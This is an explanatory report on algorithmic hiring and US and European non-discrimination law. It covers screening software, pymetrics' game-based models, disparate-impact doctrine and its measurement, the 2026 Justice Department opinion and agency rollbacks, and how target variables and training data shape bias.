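# Algorithmic hiring and non-discrimination: how the norms are built into hiring systems and how compliance is checked

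## How hiring software works and which norms apply to it

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank, recommend or reject job applicants. A hiring system can be as simple as an online form that turns away anyone without a driving licence, or as elaborate as a language model that reads a résumé and writes an assessment of it. Large employers use such systems mostly because they receive more applications than their staff can read. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Employers may not reject people because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. In many countries, they also need a good reason to keep a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately shuts out one group. Employers also want the software to find people who can do the work. Engineers have to express these legal and practical expectations as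 targets, thresholds and instructions, and someone then has to check whether the finished system meets the expectations.

### One application, step by step

A woman who left paid work for a year to look after a parent might now want a job as an analyst at a large company. Software affects her chances before she applies. The company pays an online platform to advertise the job and describes the audience it wants, and the platform's algorithm then picks who in that audience sees the advert. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment service, cites several studies of this step. In one of them, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that women were under-represented among those who saw adverts for careers in science and technology, although the targeting was gender-neutral. The employer has no record of someone who never sees the advert, so later counts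 of who got through will not include her.

Suppose she does see it and applies. Her résumé goes into an applicant tracking system, a database the employer uses to follow each application from stage to stage. A program called a parser finds the dates, degrees and job titles in the résumé and copies them into fields. If the parser misreads a date, every later step uses the wrong date.

Software then filters applications on these fields and can reject one within seconds. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Their report, *Hidden Workers* (2021), found that most recruiting software excludes people who miss certain criteria, whatever their other qualifications. Applicants can be excluded for lacking a college degree or for a gap in full-time employment, which could be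 a year spent looking after a parent. Among employers, 88% agreed that the process screens out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they do not match the exact terms of the job description, and 94% agreed that this happens for middle-skill jobs.

A search can also filter candidates. At Barcelona Activa, the agency that Galdón-Clavell audited, an analyst turns each vacancy into filters and keywords, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them for the employer. TalentClue does not disclose how it matches or ranks people. The agency does not record why an analyst chose certain keywords or which profiles the search left out, and the people left out do not receive a rejection.

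An applicant who passes the filters may get a score. Some systems compute it by comparing the skills listed in the résumé with the job description. Others set a test, and the best-documented one is the test that the vendor pymetrics sold. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Employers sent each applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. A statistical model turned the record of play into a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 yielded "recommend" and a number below it "do not recommend", although some clients preferred three or five grades. On average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Pymetrics kept the game data for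 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied for another job through the same vendor.

Video assessments work in much the same way but use different input. The applicant records answers to fixed questions, software extracts features such as the words she used, and a model scores them. These assessments are common among the largest companies. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the algorithms of HireVue, a vendor best known for video interviews, according to figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

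Human review comes last, and it is less likely to rescue a poorly scored applicant when a position draws many applications. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404, too many for anyone to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. A poor score is less final when there are fewer applications. In earlier work they cite, employers still shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom the software had ranked in the bottom half. Ranking can also end an application without any cut-off in the software, as when a recruiter interviews the top 20 of 500 applicants and rejects the other 480 without reading their applications.

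### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

The programs that do this filtering and scoring differ in where their criteria come from, which matters a good deal to anyone inspecting them. A person writes the criterion for a keyword rule. Anyone with access to the settings can read "reject if no degree" and know what the rule does, though not necessarily whom it disadvantages most.

A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples to sort cases into categories, so it has no such line to read. For each client, pymetrics took the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones, and the model learned which patterns of play separate the two. The employer's main influence was choosing those employees, which largely determines what the model rewards. The model can pick up something connected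 with sex or race even if nobody mentions either, because an input such as a postcode or a hobby can serve as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected characteristic. However, such a classifier always gives the same score for the same data, which makes it easier to study than a human recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues were able to have 495 pymetrics models score 939 past applicants, including models for jobs that those people had never applied for.

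Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary words. A recruiter can paste in a job description and a résumé and ask for a score out of ten, without supplying data on past hires or a list of keywords. The model applies whatever associations it learned from its training text, including associations with names. Its answer can change with the wording of the request, and sometimes between two identical requests. A recruiter can easily tell the model to ignore sex and race, but only experiments can show whether it does.

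Commercial products often combine these techniques, and may screen the same applicant with a keyword rule, a classifier and a language model without the applicant knowing about any of them.

### How many employers use such systems

Published figures for employers' use of hiring software range from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, mostly because the surveys count different things. SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that survey, 27% of respondents reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in their HR work. The latter figure was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. SHRM did not weight the answers, so they may not represent American employers as a whole. (The report gives the sample size as 1,908 in the text but 1,722 in the notes on method.)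 The recruiting figure includes tools that do not reject applicants, such as those for scheduling interviews and placing adverts, and it may miss keyword filters because respondents may not think of them as AI.

The figure of over 90% comes from Fuller and colleagues. It is the share of employers surveyed in three countries in 2020 that used recruiting software to initially filter or rank candidates, by any technique. Bommasani and colleagues restate it as over 90% of US employers relying on hiring algorithms, which is true only if a rule about degrees counts as an algorithm and the sample represents employers across the US. Another figure, 73%, comes from MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). The company, which sells help with résumés, polled 1,000 HR employees online in March 2026, so it counted individuals rather than firms.

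SHRM's 27% is the most useful of these figures for AI in the current sense. None of the surveys measures the share of applications that pass through a hiring system. That share is probably well above the share of employers who use one, because the largest organisations use AI most and presumably also attract the most applicants.

### What the norms require

Equal treatment, the most familiar norm, requires that two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic get the same result. A breach, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating an applicant differently because of the characteristic. Clear examples are a model that lowers applicants' scores for being women and a recruiter who applies the employment-gap filter only to women.

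The ban on unjustified exclusion covers rules that apply equally to everyone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to performance. The court held that good intentions were no defence. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a neutral rule is discriminatory if it disproportionately excludes one group and the needs of the job do not justify it. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination.

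Employers say they want to select on ability, or merit, but US law does not generally require a private employer to hire the best applicant, or even to use a test that works. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together, encourage every employer to use valid procedures, meaning ones whose scores measure or predict what the job requires. They call for a validity study only where a procedure has an adverse impact on some group. These agencies would therefore have no grounds to object to a hiring system that selects at random, and so equally across groups.

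The duty to accommodate disability differs from the other norms because it requires employers to treat some people differently. An applicant with a hand tremor may need more time for a game that measures reaction speed, and a deaf applicant needs captions in a video interview. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must make reasonable adjustments like these unless they would cause it undue hardship. The Uniform Guidelines do not apply to disability or age, which fall under separate statutes. They do not treat recruitment as a selection procedure, so their numerical test does not apply to job advertising. They also do not settle who is legally responsible for a vendor's model, which is at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of recruiting software.

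### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

In the first of three steps in a US disparate impact claim, the applicant has to show a disparity and tie it to a particular practice. A filter on employment gaps, for example, may well exclude more women than men, because women more often leave paid work to care for relatives.

If the applicant succeeds, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce data showing that analysts with recent gaps perform worse. Under the Uniform Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking people by the same score if ranking has a greater adverse impact. A pass mark should normally match what counts as acceptable proficiency among the existing workforce. In a model like those of pymetrics, a score of 0.5 marks resemblance to current employees, which may not be the same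 as acceptable proficiency.

An employer that proves its case can still lose at the third step if the applicant shows that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another selection method that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller gap between groups. One possible alternative is a short test of the skills an analyst might have lost during a year away. In court the applicant must identify the alternative, but under the Uniform Guidelines the employer should look for one whenever it has to study validity.

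The federal government now disputes much of this framework. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that such liability may exceed constitutional limits, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to The National Law Review. But the opinion did not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as SHRM explained.

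European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates indirectly if a rule that looks neutral would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant can therefore argue from the rule's likely effect without first obtaining the employer's statistics. European law has no numerical threshold like the American ones. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law lack one, and used the US benchmark for the Barcelona audit. The EU's AI Act will add duties of risk management, human oversight and monitoring for AI used in recruitment, which it classes as high-risk. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the deadline for those duties to 2 December 2027.

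### Measuring the disparity

The first step of the American claim requires a measure of adverse impact. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for the analyst's job, and the hiring system selects 100 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through, is 50% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, the federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, as evidence of adverse impact.

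Now divide every number by ten, so that the system selects 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is still 0.6, but the selection of one more woman would lift it to 0.8, and luck could easily account for one woman. Statisticians therefore also ask how often chance alone would produce so large a gap if both groups really had the same prospects. Bommasani and colleagues use the standard two-sample test for this:

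z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap due to chance, and it shrinks as the groups grow. In the larger example, p is 130/300, or 0.433, the denominator is 0.061, and z is 0.20 / 0.061, or about 3.3. In the smaller one, the denominator is 0.192 and z is about 1.0. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Chance alone would produce a z that large about one time in twenty, and a z of at least 3.3 about one time in a thousand.

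| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The last row shows why significance alone is not enough. A difference of two percentage points is small, but with 20,000 applicants it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio measures the size of a gap, and z measures how confident one can be that the gap is not due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact only if it fails on both measures.

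The agencies' Uniform Guidelines apply the four-fifths rule flexibly. A gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A gap that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant. In that case the agencies can look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. If an employer kept no data and a group is under-represented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The agencies first compare results for the whole selection process for a job. If those show no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the individual stages, so they can miss a filter that disadvantages one group when a later stage offsets it.

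Software developers have often treated a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as the legal definition of fairness. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, argue that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test that flags some practices that need no scrutiny and misses others that do. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a filter accepts 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84 and the filter passes the test, although it rejects women at four times the rate of men. If another filter accepts 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75 and the filter fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

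All these calculations require data on who applied and which group each person belongs to. Only 40.2% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had stated their race, and Barcelona Activa cannot count the people its searches passed over. Even with complete records, these calculations would directly test only one of the norms. A system can have a good impact ratio even if it would have scored the woman with the gap year higher under a man's name, if its scores are unrelated to who becomes a good analyst, or if it relies on a video interview that a deaf applicant could not use.

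## The legal dispute over rules that produce unequal outcomes

The US government has changed its position on the ban on unjustified exclusion, the norm that impact ratios test. For almost fifty years, federal agencies expected an employer to justify a large gap in selection rates, whatever the employer's motives. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that this approach is unconstitutional. The two sides disagree about whether disparate impact is a wrong in itself or only evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. The disagreement matters for hiring software because a trained model can produce a large gap that nobody intended.

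### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

In *Griggs*, the case about diplomas and tests at a power company, the trial court found that the employer did not intend to discriminate. That finding was open to doubt, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, according to a history that the Office of Legal Counsel cites. The Supreme Court left the finding alone but still ruled unanimously for the Black employees. In the opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the justices reasoned that Congress had directed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Court repeated in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) that Title VII is not concerned with an employer's good intent. Courts of that period made employers prove a strict business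 necessity even for seniority rules, according to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022). The paper describes the early statute as economic legislation too, meant to remedy Black unemployment and poverty.

The Uniform Guidelines turned the doctrine into a procedure. An employer whose selection method has an adverse impact can validate it in three ways. A criterion-related study checks whether scores correlate with job performance, for example whether analysts whom a model scored highly later earned better ratings. For content validity, the employer shows that the test samples the work itself, such as by giving analysts a spreadsheet exercise. Construct validity requires evidence that the test measures a trait, such as processing speed, and that the trait matters for the job.

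Validation studies require extensive documentation. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content validity study and 25 for a construct validity study. The items include the averages and spread of all scores and an account of any statistical corrections.

Yet the Guidelines were never binding like a statute. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The Guidelines had authority largely because judges long accepted their methods as the standard way to prove business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

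### The 1991 Act and the firefighters' exam

In 1989 the Supreme Court made it harder to win claims over rules that produce unequal outcomes. *Wards Cove v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most workers on the canning line were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The court held that this contrast was not enough to establish a case. The workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap and persuade the court that the company's business justification failed.

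Congress reversed the second of these holdings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer. The Act still requires claimants to identify a particular practice, but if they can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Claimants could use this exception against a trained model in which dozens of inputs interact.

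The same Act limits how an employer can respond to a gap by barring it from adjusting scores on employment tests, setting different pass marks or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment services that had reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. A vendor that lowered a model's pass mark from 0.5 to 0.4 for Black applicants only would almost certainly break this rule, even if the change brought the impact ratio to 1.

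*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) extended the problem from adjusting results to discarding them. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, which makes the impact ratio for Black candidates about 0.54. Under the city's rules, only the ten highest scorers, all of them white, were eligible for the eight vacancies. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well on the exams sued.

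They won by five votes to four. The majority held that rejecting the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer could defend doing so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The poor ratio alone did not meet that standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence either that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact, and it had neither. The court still allowed employers to consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while designing a test. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by comparing several models before it uses one than by withdrawing a model's rankings after applicants have received them.

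Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had only postponed deciding whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional.

### The Justice Department's argument

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, put that question to the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026. Executive agencies normally treat the office's answers as binding, though courts do not have to follow them.

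The office began with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate intentionally by race. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that an unequal effect alone does not breach this guarantee. Title VII likewise forbids acting against a person "because of" race, sex or another listed trait. The office then argued that nearly every employer is exposed to a claim, because nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group. It said the easiest protection is to watch the racial make-up of the people selected and change the process until the numbers seem unlikely to prompt a claim, and that an employer that does this is making decisions by race. The government may not order private employers to make decisions this way, and in the office's view it may not pressure them into it through the threat of liability either.

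The office considers the Guidelines unconstitutional because they hold an employer responsible for a gap regardless of the employer's likely intent. The employer can avoid responsibility only with a study so demanding that racial balancing may look easier. The office called the result a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". It also objected to separate 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which encouraged employers to set goals and timetables by race and sex.

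The office did not call the statute itself void. When a law can be read two ways, government lawyers and courts prefer the reading that avoids a constitutional conflict. The office therefore read disparate impact as an evidentiary tool, a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Scalia had raised this idea in *Ricci*. The office also drew support from two Supreme Court cases outside employment law. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing but warned that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

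The office used these cases to derive limits on each step of a claim. It regards all of these limits as necessary to keep Title VII constitutional.

- **Business necessity.** The employer has to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and other selection procedures count as job-related to begin with, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job fails.
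- **Causation.** The claimant must show that the particular practice produced the gap, as opposed to outside circumstances or something else the employer does.
- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, with cost taken into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer prevails.

The last of these makes intent relevant again. An employer that rejects an equally good method with a smaller gap probably had some reason to want the gap, whereas one that rejects a more expensive method may just be saving money.

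Under the opinion, claimants may still use statistics to help show that an employer discriminated on purpose. The office declined to address age discrimination, which falls under another statute and raises a different constitutional question. Its reading applies to disparate-impact claims by white and male applicants, who, in the office's view, have the same right to bring them as anyone else.

### Replies to the opinion

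The main difficulty for the Office of Legal Counsel is *Griggs*, which the Supreme Court has never overruled. The employees in that case won despite a finding that their employer, Duke Power, had no discriminatory intent. The office replied that the facts still showed a serious risk of intent. It also pointed to the justices' use of a fable in which an animal knowingly offers a guest milk in a vessel the guest cannot drink from. The fable may explain why the justices were suspicious of Duke Power, but it fits poorly with their statement that the absence of intent did not make the company's tests lawful. Both sides can cite *Albemarle*, which contains the passage on good intent but also one that treats the existence of a less discriminatory alternative as evidence of a "pretext" for discrimination. The office relies on the second passage.

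The wording of the 1991 Act is a second problem. Employers must show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", which seems stricter than requiring a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Congress said it was codifying these concepts as the Supreme Court had set them out in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. For alternatives, it adopted the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, cost included. It adds the words "equally effective", which are not in the statute, in square brackets when quoting it. The rule also appears in an earlier opinion, from 1988, but only four justices joined that part.

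A strict causation limit could also defeat claims like the one that succeeded in *Griggs*. Duke Power's diploma rule excluded more Black applicants largely because North Carolina had given them inferior, segregated schooling, which is clearly an outside circumstance.

Defenders of the doctrine can answer the argument about incentives by pointing out that the law already forbids racial balancing, as the New Haven case showed. The office argued in a footnote that the same case proves the pressure is real, because New Haven took race-based action without strong evidence that it would be liable. But one city does not show how often employers react this way, and the office offered no count. The strength of the pressure depends mostly on how hard it is to prove business necessity. A large company that can easily validate its test has little reason to balance by race, but the office's worry is more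 plausible for a firm that hires six people a year and cannot run a meaningful criterion-related study.

Title VII remains in force regardless of which side is right. The National Law Review notes that state agencies and private plaintiffs can enforce it, and some states and cities have stricter rules of their own. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can sue even if the agency declines to pursue the charge. If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers would no longer have an agency-approved method of proving their defence. Courts might continue to apply the same validation principles, since those principles rest on decades of research and precedent, but it is not yet known whether they will.

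### What federal agencies have changed

In April 2025, before the legal opinion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and the Justice Department to start removing them. That December the department deleted disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal money. It had more discretion there than in employment, because Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI.

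Agencies moved faster after the June opinion. The EEOC withdrew its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines on 6 July 2026. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then issued an interim rule that removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations on federal hiring. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and should have little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection methods that are job-related, professionally developed and based on an analysis of the job. OPM therefore still requires evidence that a test fits the work, but it has dropped the framework that tied this requirement to gaps between groups.

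In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Later that month a Labor Department rule took effect, ending the regulations on equal opportunity at federal contractors (OFCCP, 2026, *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*).

The EEOC's version of the Uniform Guidelines is still in place. In its July agenda, the commission planned to issue the final rescission in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The EEOC says the rescission will not change how the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines interpret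 them.

A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records that the Guidelines call for, including those that allow employers' selection decisions to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. The law firm Seyfarth found no explanation in the agenda for handling this change separately. The reason may be that the EEOC can withdraw its own interpretation of Title VII without asking for public comment, but normally has to consult the public before repealing binding regulations, which include the recordkeeping duties.

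The effort to end workforce demographic reporting is further along. Since 1966 large employers have filed an annual report, now called the EEO-1, that counts their workers by race, ethnicity, sex and job category. It applies to private employers with at least 100 employees. The EEOC put the cost to employers at about $273 million a year. It proposed abolishing the report in July 2026, and most commenters at an August hearing opposed the plan, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rolling Back Certain Workforce Data Requirements, but Employer Obligations Remain* (2026). On 8 December the commissioners voted 2–1 to go ahead, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Employers' duty to file ends once the commission publishes the final rule and it takes effect.

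Lucas argued that the reports raise serious constitutional concerns and that companies had used the figures to favour some groups in hiring and promotion. The commission can still subpoena such data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators would lose a quick way to decide which employers to look at.

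Losing the EEO-1 data affects the oversight of hiring systems indirectly. The EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so nobody could have used it to calculate a model's impact ratio. At most, it gave a reason to look more closely at a company's hiring. The applicant records needed for the calculation fall under the recordkeeping part of the Guidelines, so the less publicized proposal on that part may matter more for this purpose.

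### One model under both readings

Suppose a company screens applicants for analyst jobs with a trained classifier that does not use race as an input. The classifier passes 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, the impact ratio is 0.7, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A rejected Black applicant sues, but nothing in the company's emails or the model's settings suggests that anyone wanted this result.

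Under the established reading, these figures satisfy the first step of the claim, and the company has to prove that the scores are job-related. Under the June opinion, the company starts with a presumption in its favour, and the applicant has to show that the model itself caused the gap. The likely outcome then depends on the other evidence.

| What the evidence shows | Established reading | June 2026 opinion |
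|---|---|---|
| No validity study, but the inputs look relevant to the job | Applicant probably wins | Company probably wins |
| A sound study links scores to performance, and nobody identifies an alternative | Company wins | Company wins |
| Another model predicts equally well at the same cost with a smaller gap, and the company refuses it | Applicant wins | Applicant probably wins |
| Another model has a smaller gap but costs more or predicts slightly worse | Could go either way | Company wins |
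| The scores have no plausible link to the job | Applicant wins | Applicant probably wins |

In the last case, the opinion would still require the applicant to identify an equally effective alternative. That should not be difficult, because choosing applicants at random would work as well as using a model that predicts nothing.

The readings differ most in the first row. A company that bought its model from a vendor may never have studied whether the scores predict how well its own staff perform. That is a serious weakness under the Guidelines, but under the June opinion a plausible explanation of the inputs may be enough. The opinion does not mention software, but its presumption covers selection procedures in general.

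A company that discovers the ratio of 0.7 before launch cannot lower the pass mark for Black applicants under either reading. After *Ricci* it could still redesign the model, perhaps by dropping an input that widens the gap and adds little accuracy. But the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this would cover an engineer who removes the input because of the gap. Under the same opinion, an employer is still liable if it refuses an equally good alternative with less disparate impact, and the office did not explain how a company should compare models for impact without risking a claim of intentional discrimination. The safest course is probably to remove the input for a reason unrelated to race, such as a test showing that it does not help predict job performance.

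## How merit and non-discrimination are written into a hiring system

Merit and fairness enter a hiring system through separate design choices, so a company that wants to narrow a gap between groups in its model's results can intervene at several points. These choices include what the model predicts, whose data it learns from, what information it uses about each applicant, what its training optimises, where the pass mark lies and what appears on the recruiter's screen. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, showed how such choices can disadvantage a group, and concluded that the harm is almost always unintentional. Pymetrics' models are a useful example of most of these choices because outside researchers have seen the company's code and records.

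### The target

A trained model predicts something measurable, called the target variable. Nobody can measure "a good analyst" directly, so the designers substitute something the company has on record. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that reasonable people will disagree about which substitute to use, and that each choice can affect protected groups differently.

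| Target | What merit comes to mean | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Being someone the company's recruiters would have picked | The model copies their prejudices |
| Managers' ratings | Impressing a manager | Managers may underrate some groups |
| Sales figures | Doing the part of the job that is easy to count | Some staff had better territories or clients |
| Retention | Staying in the job | People with caring duties or long commutes may score badly |
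| Resemblance to current staff | Being like the people already there | Past exclusion shapes who is there to resemble |

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, identified three ways in which the choice of target can lead to unequal results. The target may be correlated with sex or race. For example, retention is correlated with sex if women leave more often to care for relatives. The company may measure the target less accurately for some groups, for example if managers give disabled employees lower ratings for equally good work. Or the available data may predict the target less well for some groups, so the model makes more mistakes about them.

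Suppose a company defines its good analysts as the 20 who completed the most projects. Part-time staff complete fewer, so if most part-timers are women, the list will probably contain mostly men. Counting projects per hour worked could produce a different list from the same records. A programmer could implement either definition without making a technical error or noticing that it was a choice. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an online simulator meant to make the choice visible. Users define a good employee in two ways, using the same real psychometric test data, and see how the resulting hiring models differ in fairness.

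Employers do not always supply the target. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined the websites of 18 assessment vendors. Eight offered models built from the client's own data, eight tailored an assessment to the client without such data, and three sold ready-made ones. Some offered more than one kind, and three did not make clear which kind they offered. Without client data, the definition of merit depends more on the vendor's view of which traits a job needs.

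### What a pymetrics model learns to reward

Once the designers have a target, they need examples of people who meet it. Barocas and Selbst described two ways these examples can mislead a model. The labels may reflect prejudice, as when a company has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and the model learns to do the same. The sample may also underrepresent some people. If only a few older employees do a job well, and their qualifications differ from those of their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn to favor the younger group's qualifications.

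*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) described how pymetrics chose the positive and negative examples for its models. Pymetrics paid for the audit reported in the paper and employed four of the eight authors, but the outside researchers kept final control over what they published. A pymetrics analyst first asked the client about the job and how it measured performance. The client had employees play the games and supplied data on their work. High performers, usually 50 to 100 of them, formed the "in group" of positive examples. For the "out group" of negative examples, pymetrics sampled past players to resemble the likely applicants. Bommasani and colleagues described the positive examples only as current employees, so the in group may not have been limited to high performers for every client.

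Even if the high performers are well chosen, the model learns to distinguish them from people in general, not from colleagues who do the job badly. Suppose cautious people tend to become analysts, so that good and bad analysts alike take few risks in a gambling game. Caution would then separate the in group from the out group, and the model would score cautious applicants higher, even though caution doesn't distinguish good analysts from bad ones. A model trained with the company's weak analysts as negative examples would give caution no weight. The out group probably also includes some people who would make excellent analysts, but the training treats them as negative examples. The two groups may also play differently because the employees already have the job, while many of the other players were presumably trying to get one.

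The model therefore learns to give higher scores to candidates who play like the employees the client chose. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of vendors from a British perspective, uses the term "fit-to-role score" for the result. Such a score may still be useful, because a company that hires well will have staff who differ from the public partly in ability. But the training procedure cannot separate ability from other things the employees share, such as an interest in finance or having got past the same recruiters. Wilson and colleagues did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters for job performance.

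### Inputs and proxies

A model can assess merit only from the data it receives. The pymetrics code that Wilson and colleagues audited used 64 features, all from 12 games. For the applicant who left work to look after a parent, this has an advantage over a résumé filter because the data omit her gap year, but they also omit her experience as an analyst.

Coarse inputs can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Barocas and Selbst gave the example of employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so these employers overlook more of the capable people in those groups. More detailed information would help, but it costs more than the university's name, which employers get free from the résumé.

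Developers even have to choose how to handle missing data. Pymetrics normally excluded players who had missed more than two games, and filled smaller gaps with the median value for the feature. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full audit report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, found that filling these gaps affected demographic groups differently, but not enough to substantively change the results of the fairness tests.

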